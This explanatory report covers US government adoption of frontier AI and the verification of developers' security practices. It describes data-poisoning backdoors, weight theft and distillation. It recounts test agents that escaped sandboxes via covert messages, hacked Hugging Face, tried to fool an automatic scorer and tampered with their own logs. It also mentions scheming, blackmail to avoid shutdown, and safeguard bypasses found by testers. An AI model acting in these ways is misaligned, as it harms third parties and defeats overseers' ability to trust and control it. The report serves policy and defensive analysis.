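# Government and military adoption of advanced AI, and the verification of its developers

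## What does it mean for a government to adopt frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Since 2025 the United States government has been putting such models into the daily work of its military and civilian agencies, though the civilian use is less publicly documented. It mostly buys the same products businesses do, with changes for security.

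Government adoption of frontier AI ranges from a clerk having a chatbot fill in a travel form to a military command running a model inside its intelligence software. The clerk's office can accept knowing very little about the company behind the tool, but it is much less clear whether the command can.

### Models, weights and networks

Most frontier models are large language models, which take in text and produce text, such as summaries or working computer code. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes their output as "convincing but not always correct".

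The developer (the company that trains the model) starts with an enormous set of numbers and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes text, until its predictions are good. Further training shapes how the model responds to people, including what it refuses to do. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as files. Someone who copies the files can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring, and someone who can change the files can change how the model behaves. The model is hard to inspect even for someone who has the files, because nobody can yet read billions of weights the way a programmer reads ordinary software line by line.

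An agency can access a model in three main ways. The simplest is the public cloud, where staff, like any paying customer, send text over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. A government cloud feels the same to the user, but its servers are separate and the government has approved them for sensitive data. The third is a classified network, which is closed off from the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside it.

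The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War) grades these environments by "Impact Level". Impact Level 5 (IL5) is for sensitive but unclassified data, including controlled unclassified information. IL6 is for secret data. IL7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

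The route an agency uses to access a model affects how much the developer can see. In a public cloud, the developer can usually monitor for misuse and can replace the model with a new version overnight. On a classified network, the developer can't do most of that monitoring, and each new version has to be delivered to the network. On either route, the model was trained earlier, on machines the agency doesn't run.

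### The American record since 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the companies may have received far less. The contracts were for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching a set of files and then drafting a form.

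The CDAO also listed less conspicuous ways to access the models. Combatant commands and the Joint Staff could use them through an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage. Other staff used them inside data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. A soldier can therefore depend on a frontier model without opening a chatbot, through software from at least one company other than the model's developer.

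The War Department (2025) made a major push to adopt generative AI on 9 December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a portal for military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. The first model on it was Google's Gemini for Government, cleared for IL5. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the push and described their tools as "homebrew, bespoke models".

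By official counts, GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of opening, 1.3 million by the start of May and 1.5 million in June. By the end of August, the Department of War counted 1.7 million users out of more than 3 million personnel.

It is harder to tell how many of these people use the platform regularly. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that all 1.5 million users in June logged on daily. DefenseScoop (2026) gave the same number but said only that they used the platform, and in September Mazol put near-daily users at about half a million, so the lower figure is the better guide to regular use. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total of 1.7 million. Mazol's figure had probably become outdated since August,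 though the two counts may also measure different things.

Prompt counts give a rougher measure of how deeply people use the tool. In May the War Department counted "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Across 1.3 million people, that is an average of roughly 15 to 75 prompts each, or at most one every two days. Some people obviously sent far more, so many of the others must have tried the tool and stopped using it.

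User counts also don't measure whether the work is good, and Fortune (2026) judged in June that this was still unclear. One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that twenty minutes with a paid Claude account at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The same official couldn't use GenAI.mil to build agents, the programs that carry out those chains of steps. Yet DefenseScoop (2026) had reported in April that defence staff had used the platform to create 100,000 of them. Either people have different tools, or the department's count uses a much less demanding definition of "agent" than the official does.

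All of this work was unclassified. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put frontier AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7, "for lawful operational use". The first list had seven companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and Oracle joined the same day. The department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which overstates the role of some. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a mix of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which mainly host and run models that others have trained. Breaking Defense found that some of the eight already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The announcements gave neither a start date nor a price.

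Anthropic was missing from the list because it and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on how the military could use Claude. Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, so removing it required a migration, which Michael estimated was about 90% complete by September. He also said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been in trouble even without the dispute if that model had fallen behind its rivals.

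GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, got its second and third suppliers on 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini, both at IL5. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok as a tool for jobs like market research for people who buy equipment. OpenAI had announced its part more than six months earlier, on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing in between. Mazol expects frontier models to spread next across the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with clearances.

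There is less evidence of AI adoption by civilian agencies. The CDAO said in July 2025 that it was working with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to bring AI to the wider federal government and use its combined buying power. The same week, TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI* (2025) reported that federal agencies would be able to get Grok. Both are purchasing arrangements, which are weak evidence of use. Still, the work is probably similar. A contracting officer at Fort Hood uses GenAI.mil to speed up contract paperwork, and every civilian department has people who do the same job.

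### Three things to trust

An intelligence analyst might ask a model on a secret network to condense forty reports on activity at a foreign port into one page for a commander. The analyst is then relying on the model's behaviour, the system it runs in, and the developer that made it. Each can fail independently, and the agency can see some of them much better than others.

The model's behaviour is the easiest thing to check. The analyst can compare the page with the forty reports to see whether the model dropped a ship or invented a date. The agency can check more broadly by writing a few hundred test cases with known answers, counting the model's errors, and repeating the tests whenever the model changes. But it can't try every input. If someone had trained the model to leave out one particular ship, tests that didn't include that ship wouldn't reveal it.

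There is little public evidence of even ordinary testing. When the War Department launched GenAI.mil, it wrote that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (made-up claims presented as fact), but it gave no error rate for Gemini with or without search.

The system is everything around the model, such as the servers, logins, stored files and network. This is familiar territory for the agency, which decides who gets an account, can log every question the analyst asks, and can hire people to try to break in. The agency can also check some of the developer's promises itself. OpenAI promised to keep GenAI.mil data inside the government environment and not to train its public or commercial models on it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. An agency that controls the network can watch whether data leaves.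 If none does, OpenAI could hardly use it to train those models.

Vincent describes Impact Level 5 (IL5) as an authorisation for *environments* that store and process sensitive unclassified data. On that description, IL5 accreditation doesn't cover how OpenAI trained the model or who could have tampered with it during training, though readers could easily assume it does.

The analyst's agency has the least visibility into the developer. It can ask the company who is able to copy or change the weights, whether anyone has broken in, and how last week's version differs from the one the agency tested in the spring. It can also ask whether the company's staff caught the model evading its safeguards, and what they did about it. The agency can read what the company publishes too, but the evidence behind the answers is on the company's premises. A failure there may not show up in the analyst's work.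 If a spy copied the weights last month, today's summary of the port reports would look the same.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bill now before the Senate would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, what break-ins or sabotage they have suffered, and when their models have got around safeguards. The bill hints that the Pentagon may not routinely receive this information, since senators don't usually write a law to obtain what a department already gets. However, some companies may hand over part of it in confidence under their contracts.

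Michael's remedy for dependence is to use several suppliers instead of one. This helps if a company falls behind or withdraws, but it doesn't make the companies more transparent, and it gives the Pentagon more of them to understand. It also works best when the department knows which supplier to move away from, which it may not know if the problem is a security failure inside a developer.

### Two claims

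Two claims about this blind spot come up again and again, often in the same breath, and they are worth pulling apart.

The first claim is that **transparency about developers lets agencies adopt frontier AI with confidence**. Transparency here means a developer's disclosure about its models and practices, either to the public or privately to a government. Agencies can adopt frontier AI without the Senate bill's reporting duties, since well over a million people took up the GenAI.mil portal in nine months while those duties were still to come. So the claim has to be about justified confidence, meaning confidence based on good reasons, which matters most for uses like the port summary, where a mistake could get people killed. Disclosure can supply those reasons only if it covers what could go wrong, is true, and reaches someone who can act on it.

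The second claim is that **verifying developers' security practices belongs in national security policy**. Security practices are what a developer does to protect its weights, code, data and staff access against theft, sabotage and spying. Verification goes further than disclosure because someone has to check the developer's account against evidence the developer doesn't control. Senator Jim Banks, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that adversaries are working to steal the technology and "exploit any weak link". A foreign service that steals a model capable of helping with cyberattacks benefits whether or not an American agency bought that model. The second claim could therefore be right even if disclosure did nothing for adoption, and it could be wrong even if the first claim is right, if the expense and delay of the checks outweighed the harm from the thefts they prevent. Officials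 are keenly aware of time pressure. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. Verification is a much smaller demand than a slowdown, but anyone who wants it in national security policy will have to show that it catches weaknesses developers would otherwise miss or keep quiet about.

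## How can a developer's weak security harm the agencies that use its models?

An analyst who uses a model to summarize forty reports on a foreign port depends on what happens at the developer, where nobody from the agency is watching. A spy could copy the model's weights or tamper with its training. A rival company could imitate the model by querying it millions of times. The model could also behave badly in ways its developer hasn't noticed. Tampering or unnoticed flaws could introduce errors into the analyst's work, while copying or imitation would leave that work unaffected but could strengthen an adversary, which harms the country more than the agency.

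### Theft of the weights

A foreign intelligence service, or a company it helps, is the most likely to steal a frontier model, since the model is of little use without a lot of computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described Chinese companies and state-backed operatives as using "increasingly aggressive methods" to steal and subvert American AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that the greater danger is the theft of unreleased models, which developers test and use internally and which could strengthen China's military. An agency may not know that such a model exists.

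Someone who steals a developer's model can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can test it in private for months to find wording that makes it fail. If a phrase reliably makes the model skip a paragraph, an adversary could put that phrase in a document that the port analyst's model will later read. The phrase will probably work there too if the agency runs the same model. The agency would see at most one bad summary, with nothing to connect it to a theft.

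Public evidence of theft is stronger for trade secrets than for model weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy service wouldn't publicise a successful theft. The risk also depends heavily on the type of attacker, so *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) grades a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they could keep out.

### Sabotage during training

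A saboteur changes what the model learns. The saboteur could be an outsider who publishes documents that the developer then collects from the web, a contractor who writes training examples, or an employee. The most worrying result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or other trigger appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a saboteur needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models seemed to have some protection, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the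 learned numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens (fragments of words), of which the 250 documents made up roughly 420,000, or 0.00016%. These models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the poisoning was just as effective. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

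In a second experiment, closer to what an agency would fear, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models with no backdoor, so an agency that relied on those benchmarks would have approved them.

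These results don't show that someone could do the same to ChatGPT. Teaching a model to leave out one ship might take more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a cruder effect. The models were also small by current standards. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the long safety training that commercial models go through, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues say that they didn't demonstrate a successful attack from end to end. Their results do undermine the idea that a model is safe because its training data is vast, since the attack needed only 250 documents, which one person can produce.

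The agency would notice nothing until the trigger appeared. Even then, its analysts would see only a page with a mistake in it, and they already expect some mistakes.

### Insiders

An insider can steal or sabotage without breaking in. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at Google with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee with the right permissions could also steal a model's weights, or sabotage the model by slipping examples into its training data. The agency vets its own analysts, but it probably has no say in whom the developer hires to prepare that data. It would learn of a bad hire only if the developer found out and told it.

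In the 2026 defence act, Congress has the Pentagon draw up a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, wants the government to go further and treat the models themselves as possible insiders. Its *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* starts from the usual official definition, under which an insider has authorised access and takes actions that damage national security, on purpose or by accident. A model on a classified network has that access and can make mistakes, but most existing insider programmes cover only "a person" or "personnel".

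Apollo overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An agency can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it access, which it can't do with a new recruit. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a department's analysts don't all start misusing their access at once. Both differences are reasons to test models more than people.

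### Distillation through the public interface

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Developers normally use it on their own models, but they object when a competitor does it through thousands of disguised accounts.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models since at least late 2024. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the advisory put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek allegedly ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The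 three agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

The companies spread their requests across fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details. In earlier figures reported by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy honest customer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why this activity is hard to spot.

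These are accusations by one government and by the companies' competitors. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and the six companies didn't respond to requests for comment. The three agencies were careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The distiller gets an imitation of the model, which is less than a thief of the weights would get. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. But the distiller gets those abilities cheaply and can choose which of the original model's refusals to leave out.

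How far distillation reflects weak security is debatable, because a developer that sells access to a model has to let it answer questions, however well the weights are protected. Still, security flaws can make distillation cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found such a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. It let them move a model's reasoning traces, its written working, from one model to another.

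Agencies that use the original model would mostly notice no difference, but one defence against distillation could affect them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists the advisory's recommendations, which include one to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. Staff on GenAI.mil are probably safe, because the developer knows who they are. A defence contractor that sends large automated batches through a reseller looks much more like a distiller, as does a government evaluator who runs thousands of scripted questions through the public interface. Altered responses would make the evaluator's test results wrong.

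### Behaviour the developer missed or didn't report

The last kind of harm, which requires no spy or rival, occurs when a model does something its developer didn't intend and the developer either misses it or keeps quiet. The best-documented case is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another AI company during a test and OpenAI didn't realise for about a week.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to find their maximum ability. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale.

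Agents stuck on 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software store. They got onto the internet through the store and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

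OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May and acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the notes, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board.

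Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker and said the model behind it was still unknown. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators traced the intrusion to the company's own agents, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

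When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial frontier models it tried first refused to process the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory. An agency under attack could face the same refusals and also end up relying on a model from one of those companies.

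OpenAI's first explanation of the motive was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models were seeking the test's solutions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI also acknowledged in its August account that most agents already had the answers. The difference would matter to an agency deciding whether to trust the model, because falsifying records is a much more serious fault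 than looking up answers.

By 19 July the agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, so an agency using ChatGPT that week would have seen nothing unusual.

To its credit, OpenAI went public a day after making the connection and let outsiders read the agents' raw reasoning, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The case is therefore little evidence of how a developer would handle a failure that had no victim to report it. Such failures are probably more common. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies.

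### Does this conflict with defence rules?

American defence policy already requires AI to be reliable, meaning that it dependably does what its developer and user intend, and governable, meaning that people can control it and switch it off if it misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) argues that scheming, in which a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend while hiding its real abilities or aims, would violate both requirements.

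A scheming model isn't reliable, because it does what people want only while that suits its other goal. It may not be governable either, since it could interfere with oversight or shutdown to protect that goal. Because the model hides what it is doing, it could pass ordinary tests of both reliability and governability. Apollo's examples include a model that misrepresents facts to intelligence staff and one that blackmails its users to avoid being shut down.

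Apollo therefore wants agencies to test for scheming by giving models chances to disable monitoring, underperform on purpose or lie about what they did. It also wants control evaluations, which assume that the model is scheming and measure whether the surrounding safeguards would contain it. These are the more valuable part of the proposal because they don't depend on detecting the scheming. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in advance and start with low-stakes, unclassified work.

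The main doubt is how often any of this happens outside tests. Most of the examples come from researchers who built situations to provoke the behaviour, and Apollo, which sells such tests, accepts that a model that misbehaves in them won't necessarily do so in use. OpenAI's figures partly support the doubters. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

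But Hugging Face was a real company, and nobody had set out to provoke an attack on it. The agents hid what they had done from an automatic scorer, apparently to get a better score, which is less sinister than a long-term plan against their developers. The distinction may not matter much to the port analyst, because a model that edits its logs to look successful is a bad tool for intelligence work in either case.

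Nobody has a good estimate of the rate in everyday government use. The message board figure of 700 attackers out of 1,200 agents isn't a suitable estimate, because those agents had unusually hard tasks, huge amounts of time to reason and few safeguards. Some agents also read the messages and refused to join in. A hundredfold drop is a large improvement, but the remaining rate still has to be multiplied by a very large number of uses. The drop also applies to ChatGPT's particular set-up, so an agency that runs the model on a classified network with different software around it can't assume the same protection.

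### What testing the finished model can settle

Testing is good at measuring what a model can do. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) explains that, before the summer, expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. But the benchmarks didn't reveal that the models would use this capability against an uninvolved third party.

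Testing also gives a fair idea of ordinary error rates. If an agency runs 3,000 realistic cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) Even so, ten million prompts could produce as many as 10,000 failures.

The rule works only if the test cases resemble the inputs the model will get in use, and with a backdoor, an adversary picks the input. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so an agency that tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right one. More efficient searches exist, particularly for someone who has the weights, but an agency may not get the weights in a form it can study. A developer can also filter its training data before training, which an agency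 that receives a finished model can't do.

No test of a model can show that its weights were stolen, because copying the weights doesn't change them. Any evidence of the theft would be in the developer's access records and network logs.

A test result applies only to one version of a model in one set-up, and a developer may replace a cloud model many times a year or withdraw it. More training can make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them both became more common during one training run, so a clean result from early in that run would have been misleading by the end. The agency can repeat its tests after each update, as Apollo recommends, but only if it knows about the update and has time to run them before people start relying on the new version.

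Repeating old tests also finds only the problems that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI wrote its test for attacks on infrastructure after July, when it knew what had gone wrong. An agency could now run a similar test on its own network, with its own software around the model. In June, the agency would have had no particular reason to do so, because only people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs.

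## How has US policy tried to see inside AI developers?

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first federal rule to require AI developers to report on what happens inside their companies. It lasted less than fifteen months, and since January 2025 the government has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Under these agreements, officials mostly study models and offer help with security. There is little public evidence that anyone checks what companies say about their own practices.

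### The reporting order of 2023

Biden's order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it.

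The companies had to tell the government about any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were secured physically and digitally, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Much of that list concerns security practices, so of these federal measures it came closest to covering what an intelligence agency would want to ask its supplier. But the order didn't expressly require companies to disclose past break-ins or models that had got around their safeguards, and it's unclear whether a company in OpenAI's position this summer would have had to report its agents' message board.

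Until Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

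6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the order mainly concerned the next generation of models. A compute threshold is crude, and would have missed a smaller model that was very good at hacking. But a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so the government could have learned about a model and the security around it before there were any weights to steal.

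In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Each company would tell the bureau whether it had done training above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. It had already run a pilot survey and had probably received some answers, but it didn't publish them.

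The bureau might not have checked developers' answers. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule relied on written questions and answers, with no routine inspections. If a developer had written that only twenty employees had access to its weights, for example, the bureau could have inspected the company to check, but it would have had no regular practice of doing so.

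Commerce never finished the rule. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### National Security Memorandum 25

Biden's other main instrument, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024, lasted longer. It covered how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to the government, not the private sector.

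A framework that came with the memorandum banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Agencies had to examine their own use of a model, which is worthwhile, but they would not have learned from this who at the developer could change the weights.

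NSM-25 offered developers voluntary testing. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, their main point of contact and gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release. Trump left the memorandum formally in place for more than sixteen months, then replaced it in June 2026.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI

The AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also survived the change of president. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

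Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of unreleased advanced models.

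CAISI gets deeper access to models than customers do. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Removing the safeguards is sensible because they might block answers about nerve agents that the model could otherwise give in detail. Testing without them also gives evaluators an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy, though not of how hard the copy would be to steal.

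SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which the center found that someone could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. This testing verified a model but did not cover the company's security.

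An agency outside the taskforce may not benefit much from CAISI's tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. An agency that wants to know how a model performed has to ask CAISI or the developer.

Coverage of developers has improved but may be incomplete. SecureWorld wrote in May that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. Seven weeks later, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement and reported that the administration was pressing it to sign one. Meta said it hoped to do so, as the title of Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) suggests.

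CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a president or commerce secretary could close it or change its role without asking Congress. White House officials had Collin Burns removed as its director after four days because they were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI's name then changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). That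 doesn't mean anyone has altered a test result. But because the White House is also in a dispute with one of the companies the center tests, the center will find it harder to persuade outsiders that its findings are only technical.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By spring 2026 the administration's main worry about frontier models was hacking. In April Anthropic had previewed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of flaws.

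Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Industry representatives had objected, in part, that a longer review period would slow their product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

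The version he signed on 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether one of its models in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

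Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That wording limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't stop Congress from creating a licence by law.

The switch from compute to hacking ability is an improvement in one way, because hacking ability is something people fear. But the government now learns about a model later. Officials can't run a hacking benchmark on a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer could have reported a planned training run months ahead.

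The process would also leave gaps. OpenAI could have asked the NSA to assess the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, but the 30 days of access count back from a planned release, and the prototype had no release date. The order's section on frontier models mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, apparently to protect the developer's model while officials have it. The section doesn't require the developer to show how it protects the model the rest of the time.

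The agencies had until 1 August to finish. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but didn't describe the metrics or say how the government would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the framework. It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

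The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the 27 August headline of DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), but wouldn't name the companies taking part. An agency that buys a model therefore can't tell from public information whether the model went through the process or how it performed.

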